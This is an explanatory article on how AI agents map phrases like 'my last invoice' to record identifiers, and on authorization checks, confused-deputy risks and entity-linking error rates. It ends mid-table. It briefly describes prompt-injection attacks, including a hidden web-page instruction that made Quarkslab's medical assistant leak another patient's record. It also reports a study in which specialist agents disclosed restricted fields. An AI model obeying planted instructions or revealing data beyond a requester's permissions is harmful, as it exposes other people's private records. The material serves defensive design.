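# Resolving references such as "my last invoice" as an authorization decision in AI agents

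## What turns "my last invoice" into a record number?

In an AI agent, reference resolution is the step that turns a person's description of a stored record into the identifier a computer system uses for it. People ask for "my last invoice" or "the Silva reservation", but the billing or booking system behind the agent needs an identifier such as INV-2055. If the agent supplies the wrong identifier, it performs the requested action on the wrong record, which may belong to somebody else.

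### Agents, tool calls and who may do what

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes AI agents as systems that can make decisions and take actions with limited human supervision to pursue complex goals. Such an agent receives instructions, fetches more information from other systems, works through the results, may take an action, and replies. A large language model does the reasoning, but it only produces text, so it uses tool calls to reach other systems. A tool call is a short piece of structured text containing a function's name and the values to run it with, such as `get_invoice(id="INV-2055")`. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call. Many agents find and call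 their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for these exchanges.

Authentication verifies who someone is. Under the definition in NIST's *Glossary*, a person authenticates by proving control of something, such as a password or a phone, that belongs to a particular account. Programs can authenticate too, since NIST elsewhere uses the word for verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device". NIST defines authorization as a right or permission to access a system resource. When a customer logs in, authentication establishes which customer she is, and authorization lets her read her own invoices but no one else's. Neither determines which invoice she means by "my last invoice".

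Agents complicate this a little, because the program that makes the call is not the person who wants the invoice. The requester is the person the agent is currently acting for. Booth and colleagues still list how to handle these "on behalf of" cases among their open questions.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company has these three invoices in its billing system.

| Invoice | Customer | Name | Issued | Due |
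|---|---|---|---|---|
| INV-2041 | C-17 | Maria Lopez | 3 November | 31 December |
| INV-2055 | C-17 | Maria Lopez | 28 November | 12 December |
| INV-2060 | C-42 | Maria Lopez | 1 December | – |

C-17 and C-42 are different people with the same name and postcode. In early December, C-17 logs in to the company's website and types "show me my last invoice" into its support agent. She means INV-2055, which she received a few days earlier. The phrase "my last invoice" is the reference, and INV-2055 is its referent.

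The model reads the sentence and chooses a tool. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a simplified version of this choice, in which each agent has a search tool, a tool that fetches one record, and a tool that does something irreversible. Maria only wants to look, so her agent needs the search tool, or lookup, and then the fetch tool. The records that the lookup returns form the candidate set. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) defines this set as C(m, S), the records in system state S that remain plausible for the mention m. If the set holds only one record, the agent takes it; otherwise a sort order or a score has to rank them. The agent then calls `get_invoice(id="INV-2055")` and tells Maria that her last invoice is INV-2055, due on 12 December.

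The agent can pick only from the records that the lookup returns. Its final call to the server contains only the chosen record's identifier, without Maria's words. The server can therefore check whether the caller may read that record (an object-level check), but not whether Maria meant a different one.

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) puts an explicit decision step between the user's words and the query. The agent may accept a match automatically if exactly one record fits and the user is allowed to see it. If several records remain, the agent asks the user, and if none do, it stops.

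The wording of a request encourages automatic acceptance of a match. "The flight reservation for Sophia Silva", an example from Zhao and colleagues, implies that only one reservation fits, as "my last invoice" does for invoices. Some lookups reinforce this assumption. In tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, one tool takes a name and a zip code and returns the first customer who matches. Given the two Marias, it would return whichever account comes first in the store, without indicating that another matched. An agent relying on such a lookup cannot detect a collision, where two or more records fit the same description.

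NIST defines an identifier as a value that belongs to one entity within a given context and never to any other. C-17 and INV-2055 meet that definition, but a name with a postcode does not, because two customers can share both, even if they rarely do.

### Whose invoice is "my" invoice?

"My" is an indexical, a word whose reference changes with context. David Kaplan's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* covers at length, separates an indexical's character, a rule that stays the same for all speakers, from its content, which is what the rule yields on a given occasion. The rule for "I" is that it refers to the speaker, so "my last invoice" concerns C-17 when one Maria types it and C-42 when the other does.

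The phrase alone can't show whose invoice it is. That depends on who is speaking, which the login has already established. The application's own code should take the customer number from the login and put it into the lookup. A model that searches for "Maria Lopez" instead replaces a known value with a guess, and here the name matches two customers equally well.

Indexicals can also change reference when somebody repeats them. If Smith says "I am hungry" and Jones reports that "Smith said that I am hungry", "I" now refers to Jones instead of Smith. An agent can make the same mistake by passing "find my last invoice" to a second agent, particularly if that agent runs under a service account, a login that belongs to the application and not to Maria. Replacing "my" with C-17 at the start avoids this.

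The login establishes who "I" is, but not whether "my invoice" is one that person sent or received. In OpenPeppol's *Peppol International (PINT) model for Billing*, a specification for electronic invoices, a creditor sends the invoice and a debtor receives it. A self-employed designer who bills clients and pays suppliers has both kinds. As a customer of one company, Maria has only invoices she receives.

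### Which date makes it the last?

Resolving "my last invoice" requires choosing a field to sort by. Maria's last invoice is INV-2055 by issue date, but INV-2041 by due date, which is 31 December. Most people who say "my last invoice" probably mean the one they received most recently, though someone planning her December payments could well mean the one due last.

Real systems hold more dates than these. The fields in OpenPeppol's *Invoice Transaction* include an issue date, a payment due date and a tax point date. In *The Invoice object*, from the payments company Stripe, `created` is when the record was created, while `effective_at` is normally when the business finalized the invoice, and it replaces the "Date of issue" on the printed copy. Which invoice is last can depend on which of these two dates is used. If a clerk opens a draft on 1 November and finalizes it on the 30th, but opens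 and finalizes another invoice on the 15th, the first invoice is the newer one by `effective_at` and the older one by `created`.

An agent that finds the last invoice by sorting on due date can pick one that has no due date. Stripe leaves `due_date` empty on invoices that it charges automatically, and the PostgreSQL database puts empty values first in a descending sort unless the query specifies otherwise.

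The agent also can't safely leave the order to the system. Banerjee-Richards explains in *Fixed the List All Invoices endpoint not sorting invoices by default* that the business-travel company Perk used to return invoices in random order if the caller named no sort field, and that invoices occasionally went missing from the pages of results. An agent that took the top row as the last invoice would have been picking at random. Perk now puts the most recently issued invoice first, while the call in Stripe's *List all invoices* puts the most recently created one first. Both defaults are sensible, but the same request can lead to different records in the two systems.

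### What counts as an invoice?

The word "invoice" is mostly easy to resolve once someone has decided whether drafts count. In Stripe's *How invoicing works*, an invoice begins as a draft and becomes open when Stripe finalizes it. After that it may become paid, void or uncollectible. A draft is listed with the other invoices, although it has no web page or PDF for the customer to open. Stripe's sample result for its list call is a draft with no invoice number, no due date and a total of zero. If the company began a draft for Maria on 2 December, that draft would be her newest record by creation date, and an agent without a rule on drafts would present it as her last invoice.

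Documents that reverse an earlier invoice also need a rule. OpenPeppol lets the seller issue either a credit note, which has type code 381 and ordinary amounts, or a negative invoice, which has the usual invoice code, 380, and amounts with their signs reversed. A filter that keeps only code 380 therefore removes the credit note but lets the negative invoice through. The negative invoice is the wrong record for "pay my last invoice", but it may be the right one for a customer who wants to know why money came back.

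Even when a requester gives a number, the tool may not accept it as an identifier. Stripe assigns each invoice an `id` for programs and a separate `number` that appears on emails to the customer. Ahmed warns that agents can mix up kinds of identifier and suggests a registry that translates one kind into another, because an instruction in the model's prompt is too weak to prevent the error.

### The query that forgets the owner

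Once a developer has settled what the three words mean, the lookup itself is short. The two versions below differ in one line.

| Part of the query | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Source | `SELECT id FROM invoices` | `SELECT id FROM invoices` |
| Record type | `WHERE type = 'invoice'` | `WHERE type = 'invoice'` |
| Status | `AND status IN ('open', 'paid')` | `AND status IN ('open', 'paid')` |
| Owner | (missing) | `AND customer_id = :login_customer` |
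| Order | `ORDER BY issue_date DESC` | `ORDER BY issue_date DESC` |
| Rows to return | `LIMIT 1` | `LIMIT 1` |
| Result | INV-2060 | INV-2055 |

The application fills in `:login_customer` with C-17, the value it has from the login. Without that line, the query finds the newest invoice in the whole company, which is from 1 December and belongs to the other Maria Lopez.

The result looks right because the query runs without an error and returns one row, as the correct version does, with the expected name and postcode. Adding a filter on name and postcode would change nothing, since INV-2060 matches both. The only sign of the error is the customer number on the record, C-42, and it helps only if some part of the system compares it with the login.

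The mistake is easy to make with real software. Stripe's call for listing invoices has an optional customer filter, and without it the call covers all of the company's customers. That suits a bookkeeper who wants the company's latest invoices. But if an agent makes the same call for Maria with a limit of one, it gets the company's latest invoice, which may belong to another customer, as in the wrong column of the table.

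### Four ways to miss

Evaluations of agents often check whether the agent chose the right tool. Suresh Babu and Indukuri add a separate check on whether it applied the tool to the right entity. They define an entity binding failure as t = t* and ê ≠ e*, where t is the chosen tool, ê is the chosen entity, and a star marks the correct value of each. This is a wrong-record action, in which the agent is right to show an invoice but shows the wrong one. They also weight each failure by the risk of the action, from reading (low) up to deleting (critical). The weight does not depend on who owns the record, so INV-2041 and INV-2060 count as equally bad answers to Maria's request, even though the two errors affect her namesake very differently.

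If the agent shows C-17 invoice INV-2060, that is a cross-user exposure, because she sees another woman's record and any details it contains about that woman's purchases and address.

If the agent shows her INV-2041, she gets the wrong invoice, but it is one of her own. The error can still harm her. If she had asked the agent to pay her last invoice, for instance, INV-2055 could go unpaid past 12 December.

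The agent can also find the right record and send it to the wrong recipient. "Email my last invoice to Alex" contains two references, and Suresh Babu and Indukuri count such a request as a failure if either one resolves to the wrong entity. If Maria's contacts include an accountant and a former colleague, both named Alex, the agent may correctly resolve the invoice to INV-2055 but email it to the colleague. A check on whether Maria may read INV-2055 correctly passes, but it doesn't prevent her data from going to someone she did not choose.

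A reference may also match no record. If Maria asks for "my October invoice" and has none, her candidate set is empty, and under Ahmed's rule the agent stops there. An agent that instead assumes its search was too narrow may drop a filter and try again. This is dangerous because the dropped filter could be the customer number, which would make every October invoice in the company a candidate.

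## When does a wrong match expose someone else's data?

Suppose Maria's agent chooses wrongly and calls `get_invoice(id="INV-2060")`, which requests an invoice belonging to the other Maria Lopez (C-42). If the billing server refuses the call because Maria (C-17) does not own that invoice, she gets an error message and C-42's data stays private. If the server returns the invoice, Maria reads C-42's bill. A wrong match therefore exposes another user's data only if the server omits a check or checks a permission so broad that it allows the call.

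### The check that servers leave out

Many servers check what kind of request a caller may make, but not which records it may involve. C-17 is a customer and customers may read invoices, so the call goes through. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Broken Object Level Authorization?* traces broken object-level authorization to this gap. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks common software weaknesses, puts it first in its 2023 list for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call each other. In a summary quoted in *Authorization still tops OWASP top 10 API Security risks for 2023*, OWASP recommends considering object-level authorization checks in "every function that accesses a data source using an ID from the user". OWASP's full entry, *API1:2023 Broken Object Level Authorization*, adds that the problem is very common because servers usually don't fully track what the client is doing and rely on the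 ID in the request to decide which object to open.

*CWE-639*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, covers systems that fail to stop one user from reaching another user's record by changing the key that identifies it. In the entry's code example, a web page lists only the current user's invoices, but the code behind it runs `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = @id` and returns whichever invoice has that number. An attacker who bypasses the page and sends a different number gets a stranger's invoice. MITRE lists "horizontal authorization" as a term for such cases, in which two users, like the two Marias, have equal privileges but the system must still keep them out of each other's records.

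Software for AI agents has this weakness too. According to a June 2026 advisory in GCVE's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key*, the agent platform PraisonAI accepted any project ID without checking that the project belonged to the caller's workspace. A caller could therefore read, change or delete another workspace's projects.

OWASP and MITRE mainly consider an attacker who swaps identifiers on purpose, but a wrong match can happen without an attacker. C-17 typed an honest request, and the agent got INV-2060 from a lookup. MITRE suggests encryption to make valid keys harder to guess, or signatures so that the server can detect tampering. Neither would protect Maria's namesake, because the lookup gave the agent a valid key and nobody tampered with it. MITRE also advises checking on every access that the user is allowed to access the record, which works against both attacks and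 honest mistakes.

OWASP's summary covers functions that take an ID, but an agent's lookup may take only a description, such as a name and postcode. If the lookup returns whole invoices with amounts and addresses, the model has C-42's data before it calls `get_invoice`, so a check on that call comes too late.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

A server can check permissions for every record but use the wrong party's permissions. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates this with "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory, so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing information was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file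 for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own license, and could not specify which one it was using. The write would have failed under the user's authority alone. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, uses its own wider permissions to carry out a request from someone who lacks them. Hardy's user knowingly supplied the file's name, but a typing error would have destroyed the file too. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and permits its use, so finding the file and having permission to use it are no longer separate steps.

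An agent with a service account is easily confused in the same way. Stack Overflow published *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* after attackers talked Meta's support assistant into giving them Instagram accounts. The article points out that a sentence doesn't carry the caller's identity the way a direct API request does. Unless the application adds that identity back before the tool runs, the agent acts on its own authority.

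The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to demonstrate the problem. Its tool accepted any patient number, so a user logged in as patient 1 could get another patient's history by asking for it. Quarkslab then added a line to the model's instructions that limited it to the logged-in patient. This blocked the direct request, but an instruction hidden in a web page that the user gave the assistant still made it disclose the record. The disclosure stopped only when the tool itself checked that the requested patient number matched the logged-in user. Quarkslab used Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, so the demonstration is poor evidence of how often such an attack would succeed against a current model. But the check doesn't depend on the model, and it would also stop an agent that picked the wrong patient by mistake.

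### Five arrangements, one wrong invoice

Now suppose the server does run a working object-level check, and the agent makes the same mistake and requests INV-2060. Whether the server refuses depends on whose permission it checks.

The agent may use the requester's own token, a temporary credential that it presents with each call. If the token covers only C-17's account, the server finds that INV-2060 belongs to C-42 and refuses the request. C-17 gets an error but learns nothing about her namesake's purchases.

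When the agent uses a service account, its login is allowed to read every invoice because the agent has to serve every customer. The server checks that login and returns INV-2060. A developer who inspected the server for broken object-level authorization would find that it checks every record as designed. The fault is in the application, which had identified the customer as C-17 from the customer's own login but didn't use that information.

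When C-17 telephones the company, a support employee may ask the agent for Maria Lopez's last invoice and get C-42's by mistake. The requester is the employee, whose job requires access to both accounts, so the server is right to allow the fetch. C-42's data leaves the company when the employee reads the amount to the caller or emails them the invoice. The company might catch the error by comparing the invoice with the customer number on the support ticket. This has to be a check on the task, because the employee's permissions don't show which customer the request is for.

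If the requester is an accountant with many clients, a server that only compared the invoice's customer number with the requester's would refuse even the correct invoice, because the accountant is neither C-17 nor C-42. The server needs a list of the customers who have given the accountant access. If C-17 is on the list and C-42 isn't, the server refuses INV-2060. If both are on the list, which is quite possible for two people with the same postcode, the fetch succeeds, and the accountant may enter one woman's purchase in the other's books or send the invoice to the wrong woman.

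Suppose the two Marias live in the same building and the company's agent answers questions in the residents' group chat. If the agent passes on the sender's identity with each request, C-17's requests run with her permissions and the server refuses access to INV-2060. But if C-42 connected the agent to the chat, it may use her login for everyone. Then "my last invoice" from C-17 resolves to C-42's last invoice, and the server returns it because the login belongs to the invoice's owner.

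A shared channel can also expose data when the agent finds the right record. INV-2055 belongs to C-17, but if the agent posts it in the chat, all her neighbors can read it. Okta, a company that sells access-control software, retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation in which a finance chief connects an agent to a Slack channel. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget. The agent reads the salary files with the finance chief's permissions and answers in the channel, where everyone can see the chief executive's pay. Okta proposes that the agent retrieve only what every member of the channel may see. That would usually rule out personal invoices, so the agent would have to answer Maria in private.

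| Arrangement | Whose permission the server checks | Does the check stop the fetch of INV-2060? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester's own limited token | C-17 | Yes | The invoice belongs to C-42 |
| Service account | The agent | No | The agent may read every invoice |
| Support employee | The employee | No | The employee may open both accounts |
| Accountant with many clients | The accountant | Only if C-42 is not a client | The accountant may open every client's invoices |
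| Shared channel | The sender, or whoever connected the agent | Yes if it is C-17, no if it is C-42 | "My" and the login may belong to different people |

An ordinary customer is allowed to open only her own invoices, so checking the requester's permissions stops the agent from fetching anyone else's for her. Checking only the agent's service account would let those invoices through, because that account is allowed to open all of them. No object-level check can stop the agent from showing customer C-17 her older invoice, INV-2041, when she meant INV-2055, because she is allowed to see both.

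This last limit is more serious for the support employee and the accountant, because the records they may open belong to many different people. If an agent picks the wrong one of two permitted records, it can expose one customer's data to another without breaking any access rule.

### When one agent hands the request to another

A server can check a request against the requester's identity only if it receives that identity. This is harder to ensure when several agents share the work. For example, Maria's support agent may pass her request to a billing agent without the number C-17.

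*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes impersonation, where an agent acts as the user and outside services can't tell the difference, from on-behalf-of delegation, where the token names both the user and the agent. An on-behalf-of token would give the billing server C-17 to check against, as long as the server checks the user and not just the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no production-ready standard for longer delegation chains, and servers have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions from one step to the next.

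Common tools for building agents mostly leave authorization to the developer. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined four of them by running one, inspecting the code of two and reading the specification of the Model Context Protocol. They found no built-in authorization in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, and found part of what they were looking for in the protocol. Both work for a company that sells a product in this area, but none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system.

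Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated how many actions a hijacked sub-agent could take. In a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, a sub-agent given the main agent's broad credential could take all of them, while one whose credential covered only its own task could take an average of 1.5. A sub-agent that hasn't been hijacked can take the same actions with the broad credential, so a wrong identifier can lead it to any record the credential covers.

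An agent that receives a request without the requester's identity could ask for it. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested whether agents do. In the test, an employee puts an ordinary planning question to an assistant that can search only a public directory. The assistant passes the question to a specialist agent in HR, finance or security, which can open the full record of the person or project concerned. Each record has four fields that the employee is not allowed to see and never asks for. The specialist also has a tool for asking the assistant questions, which returns the employee's verified identity and the list of fields the employee is allowed to see.

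The researchers chose the other settings to make disclosure likely. The handoff does not include the employee's permissions, the specialist's instructions encourage it to trust the other agent and answer completely, the tool that reads the record filters nothing, and the restricted fields are relevant to the question. The researchers ran each of ten models nine times.

Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs (78%). This happened in one of nine runs with the most careful model and in all nine with four others. Specialists disclosed something in 73 runs, and the assistants passed it on in all but three of these. No specialist asked who the employee was or what they were allowed to see. Specialists used the question tool eight times to ask about business matters, such as which fiscal year applied, always after opening the record. Each reply also included the employee's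 identity and permissions, but no specialist used that information to hold anything back.

The figure of 70 comes from a language model that judged the answers and counted paraphrases as disclosures. An exact search for marker strings planted in the restricted fields found only 32. The higher count is more believable, because an answer that mentions an "18% unfavorable variance" reveals the forecast without copying a marker, and a separate search for telltale phrases agreed with the judge in 84 of the 90 runs. Of 30 HR runs, none revealed anyone's pay, but 21 revealed performance ratings. The specialists seem to have withheld what they judged sensitive, which doesn't reliably match what the employee is permitted to see.

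The specialists in this test opened the right record but returned too much of it, so it isn't quite a test of wrong matches. The 78% comes from a deliberately weak set-up and shouldn't be read as an estimate for systems in use. The test still bears on Maria's case, because a billing agent that never checks who the requester is cannot detect that INV-2060 belongs to a different Maria Lopez.

Ma and colleagues then required the handoff to include the requester, the target record and the fields the requester may see. Ordinary code fills in these values from the session and the access policy, and rejects a handoff without them before the specialist starts. In 20 new runs no restricted field reached the employee, though with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 16%. All 20 runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the ten models in the original test, so the model may account for part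 of the improvement. Every run also produced an answer, but an answer needed only one relevant keyword to count.

In one of the finance runs, the new check rejected three calls to the specialist because they lacked the required fields. Putting the employee's identity in the text of the question did not bypass the check. The assistant used the public directory instead, reported that the budget allocation was pending, and named the project owner as the person to ask.

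## What does entity-linking research say about the errors to expect?

Long before AI agents existed, researchers studied entity linking, the task of matching a mention in a text to an entry in a knowledge base (a collection of entries about people, places and things). *LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the Olympics in Paris and a knowledge base with two entries called Paris, one for the city and one for a novel by Zola. The linker has to choose the city. Most linking errors can also happen with invoices, but the published error rates are little help in estimating how often they will.

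Entity resolution is a different task from entity linking, despite the similar name. It means deciding which database records describe the same real-world thing, for instance whether "J. Smith, University of Athens" and a John Smith with an Athens email address are one researcher. According to *Agentic ER* (Papadakis, Korovesis and colleagues, 2026), most systems group records that might match, compare them in pairs and cluster the matches, without asking anyone or looking for more evidence.

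A company might use such a system to merge duplicate customer accounts. If the system wrongly merges the two Marias' accounts because they share a name and postcode, INV-2060 ends up under C-17. The agent's customer filter and the server's object-level check then both let the invoice through, because they rely on the customer number that the merge corrupted.

### Find, rank, choose or decline

A linker usually finds candidates, ranks them and picks one. Haffoudhi and colleagues' system starts with 64 or 200 candidates, depending on the test. A scoring model keeps the best ten, and a language model chooses among them based on their descriptions. The language model does this ten times, and the system takes the majority answer.

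The linker's accuracy is the share of mentions whose candidates include the correct entry, multiplied by the share of those mentions that it links correctly. On ZESHEL, a test built from fan wikis on subjects such as Star Trek and Lego, the supplied candidates include the correct entry for only 68% of mentions. The best version of the system links about 82% of these correctly, which is about 56% of all mentions. The usual score for this test, "normalized accuracy", leaves out mentions whose candidates don't include the correct entry.

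A linker may also be allowed to predict that a mention has no entry in the knowledge base, which is called NIL prediction. *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) separates this from a retrieval failure, where the entry exists but the search missed it. If Maria asks for an October invoice, it is a NIL case if she never had one, and a retrieval failure if the invoice is on a page of results that the agent didn't fetch. In both cases, the right answer isn't on the list the model chooses from, so declining is better than picking something.

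### One test, three scores

Suppose 100 customers each ask an agent for their last invoice. The numbers here are made up.

| Was the right invoice on the list? | What the agent did | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Chose it | 84 |
| Yes | Chose a wrong invoice | 4 |
| Yes | Declined | 2 |
| No | Declined | 6 |
| No | Chose a wrong invoice | 4 |

The agent found the right invoice for 84 of the 100 customers, so its ordinary accuracy is 84%. Its normalized accuracy is 84 out of 90, or 93%.

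Polat and colleagues use a third score, a form of F1 that gives credit for refusing to choose when the right entry is missing. F1 is a common measure that penalizes both wrong answers and missed ones. Their formula is (TP + TA) / (TP + TA + ½(FP + FA + FN)), where TP counts correct choices (84 here) and TA counts correct refusals (6). FP counts wrong choices when the right entry is on the list (4), FN counts wrong choices when it is not (4), and FA counts needless refusals (2). The result is 90 / (90 + 5), or 94.7%.

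That score is higher than the 90% of requests the agent handled properly, because the formula gives errors half weight. Polat and colleagues report a score of 90.7 for a simple keyword search followed by a language model, which by the same formula corresponds to about 83 proper outcomes in 100.

The agent chose the wrong invoice for eight customers. None of the three scores shows these errors or whose invoices the agent chose.

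### The better-known namesake

Linkers tend to prefer the more famous of two things with the same name. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, using groups of questions called AmbER sets. For example, a question about which battle Abe Lincoln fought in refers to the president, while one about which instrument Abe Lincoln plays refers to a trombonist. A program that always returns the president's page gets the first question right without being able to tell the two men apart.

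On questions about people who share a name, the best of four retrieval programs ranked the right page first for 77% of questions about the most popular person with that name and 59% of questions about the others. It ranked a namesake's page above the right one for 4% of questions in the first group and 29% in the second. Human readers, given three pages to choose from, always found the right person.

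The ShadowLink test shows that obscurity alone isn't enough to make linkers fail. In *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021) call an entry overshadowed if a more common one shares its name, as the basketball player Michael Jordan overshadows the scientist. The best of eight linkers had an F1 of 35 out of 100 on overshadowed entries, compared with 96 for human readers. On obscure entries whose names were mostly unambiguous, the best linker reached 93.

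The researchers also put each name into sentences that gave no clue to its meaning, to find each linker's default answer. For 51% of overshadowed mentions, a linker called REL wrongly gave its default answer despite the clues in the real sentence.

These systems are old, and newer ones do better. The system of Haffoudhi and colleagues, with one of its language models, gets 49% of the overshadowed entries right and 67% of their better-known namesakes. Much of this gap comes from the candidate lists supplied with the test, which sometimes lack the right entry and so cap the scores at 57% and 73%. When the right entry is listed, the model picks it about 86% of the time for overshadowed entries and 92% for the others. VERBALIZED, the linker in *Evaluating Design Decisions for Dual Encoder-based Entity Disambiguation* (2025), searches all 821,402 entries rather than these lists. One version almost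 closes the gap, scoring 65 on overshadowed entries and 67 on their namesakes.

Language models still lean towards famous answers in other tasks. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) covers 22 models on multiple-choice questions. In one example, a model chose Marguerite of Valois when the correct answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici. In adversarial versions of the questions, the correlation between an answer's popularity and its correctness was −0.89.

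Neither Maria Lopez is famous, so this bias can't explain a mix-up between them. A lookup that returns the first match, like tau-bench's, would still favor the same Maria every time. The bias could matter to a bookkeeper who asks for "the Apple invoice" and means the one from a local orchard.

### When the order of the list decides

A model can give a different answer when the same candidates are listed in a different order. In *AGNUS LLM*, Noullet, Ourgani and colleagues (2025) shuffled the candidates for mentions in news articles ten times and had three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) choose the candidate they were most confident in.

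| Model | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 59.6 | 73.0 | 13.5 |
| Mistral | 32.5 | 43.7 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 57.6 | 72.8 | 15.2 |

These differences come from an unusual way of reading off the answer. In the main setup, where Mistral writes out a candidate's name, two runs with different orders were 3.7 points apart on average.

Noullet and colleagues removed the effect by giving all candidates the same position in the model's input and preventing them from influencing one another during processing. Shuffling the candidates then no longer changed the results. But Llama 3 scored 66.4, almost the same as its previous average of 66.5, so its errors became consistent but no less frequent.

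Order seems to matter less for larger models. Haffoudhi and colleagues found that shuffling lowered their smallest model's score by 4.8 points compared with its best order, and their largest model's by only about 0.3. None of these models is near the current state of the art, so a 15-point swing would be a poor estimate for an agent built today.

The two Marias are a harder case, though, because "my last invoice" contains nothing that favors C-17 over C-42, whereas a sentence in a news article usually contains some clue to the right answer. If the lookup returns both accounts and the model doesn't know who has logged in, it may have only their order to choose by. *It Depends* (2025) tested ambiguous references of this kind with three possible referents. In one setting, models chose the third 43% of the time on average, compared with 33% for an even split.

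### When nothing on the list is right

Entity linkers often choose an entry when none matches. Haffoudhi and colleagues tested this on ESCO, a European catalogue of occupational skills, using 1,824 mentions, of which 813 had no matching entry. Their system correctly returned no match for between 5% and 39% of those 813, depending on the language model and search method. A program that always answered "none" would have scored 45% overall, higher than any of the linkers scored.

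Many tests don't measure whether a system can recognize that a mention has no entry in the knowledge base, because every mention in them has one. Historical newspapers, however, mention many people whom no knowledge base covers. *It's All About the Confidence* (Santini, van Erp and Alam, 2026) used four collections, and in three of them between 26% and 43% of mentions had no entry.

Asking the model first whether any candidate fits, and only then which one, raised F1 from 67 to 72 on one set of English newspapers and from 59 to 65 on a French set. On French commentaries on classical texts, it lowered F1 from 64 to 57. Only about 2% of mentions in the commentaries had no entry, so the extra question mostly led the model to decline when an entry existed. Whether it would help an invoice agent probably depends on how often customers ask for invoices that don't exist.

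A longer candidate list is less likely to omit the right entry, but it makes choosing correctly harder. Haffoudhi and colleagues got the best overall accuracy on ZESHEL with about ten candidates. For invoices, whose records the list contains matters more than its length. If INV-2055 is missing and the other candidates all belong to C-17, a system that must choose one gives her INV-2041. If the list covers the whole company, the system could give her anybody's invoice.

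Models sometimes answer with something that isn't on the list of candidates. When Noullet and colleagues restricted Llama 3 to the listed candidates, its F1 rose by about 5 points on average. Companies tend to number invoices in sequence, so an invented number such as INV-2056 may well match a real invoice, probably somebody else's, whereas an invented encyclopedia entry usually doesn't exist.

### "My cars"

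Most linking research deals with public names, but *Personal Entity, Concept, and Named Entity Linking in Conversations* (Joko and Hasibi, 2022) covers personal mentions such as "my cars". Its system finds the mention, searches the earlier conversation for what it refers to, and links that to Wikipedia. In the paper's example, "my cars" refers to "Life" and "Pilot", which the user has named elsewhere in the conversation.

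Finding a mention is easy, but working out what it refers to is much harder. A rule that looks for phrases starting with "my" or "our" found mentions with an F1 of 90, while the best model for resolving them reached 59 on the test set.

People also found the task difficult. The crowd workers who labeled the data agreed closely on which phrases were personal mentions (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less on what those phrases referred to (0.43). Joko and Hasibi kept only the 290 of 985 conversations in which at least three workers gave the same answer. The score of 59 therefore comes from the clearer cases, and from a small test set with only 73 personal mentions.

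*Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) includes this work and repeats the claim that existing methods do not link personal mentions. The conversational methods it cites for this are from 2021 and 2022, so the claim is weak evidence about current language models.

The task links "my cars" to an article about a model of car, which is the same for everyone who owns that model, but an insurer's agent has to find the one vehicle on this customer's policy. The rule also doesn't cover a contact's first name, such as "Alex" in "email my last invoice to Alex", because the name doesn't start with "my" or "our".

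### Near-identical rows

Encyclopedia entries give a linker a lot of information for telling candidates apart. Without the candidates' descriptions, the best version of Haffoudhi and colleagues' system fell from 83% to 73% on ZESHEL. When Noullet and colleagues presented the candidates in different ways, average F1 was 87 with web addresses, 77 with plain names, 74 with descriptions and 68 with only the entity type. The addresses probably do well because they are unique and often include a clue about the entity, as in `Abe_Lincoln_(musician)`.

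INV-2055 is unique too, but it contains no clue, and every candidate has the same type. Mehmandarov and Waaler describe this as a general tension in *A Framework for Semantic Identifier Resolution and LLM Grounding in Engineering Systems*. Highly unique identifiers tend to mean nothing to people, while descriptions people understand tend to be ambiguous. They treat resolution as a relation between descriptions and direct references, such as database keys, where one description can match several keys or none. In their example, a pump is labeled P-4321, but another plant may use the same tag, so they look up the tag together with its context. For an invoice, that context would be the customer number.

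Albuquerque, Santos and colleagues link the item descriptions on invoices for public purchases of medicine. This identifies what a buyer bought but not whose invoice it is, so it addresses a different question from resolving "my last invoice".

Public benchmarks also favor questions that a reader can answer from the text alone. Chen and colleagues kept only questions with enough information to identify one person. Maria's request would not meet that condition, but a database can filter by the customer number from her login and sort by date without judging meaning. Invoices are therefore harder than encyclopedia entries for a model that reads a list of rows, but easier for a query with the right filter. This means we can't predict the query's error rate from the model's benchmark score.

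### Why 95% accuracy does not mean 5% exposure

An accuracy of 95% means that 5% of requests went wrong in some way, but not every error exposes one user's record to another. The rate of cross-user exposure is W × O × R, where W is the share of requests that lead to a wrong record, O is the share of those records that belong to someone else, and R is the share of those that the server lets through.

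Suppose three agents each handle 1,000 requests and get 950 right. These numbers are made up as well.

| Agent | Needless refusals | Customer's own wrong invoice | Another customer's invoice, blocked | Another customer's invoice, shown | Exposure rate |
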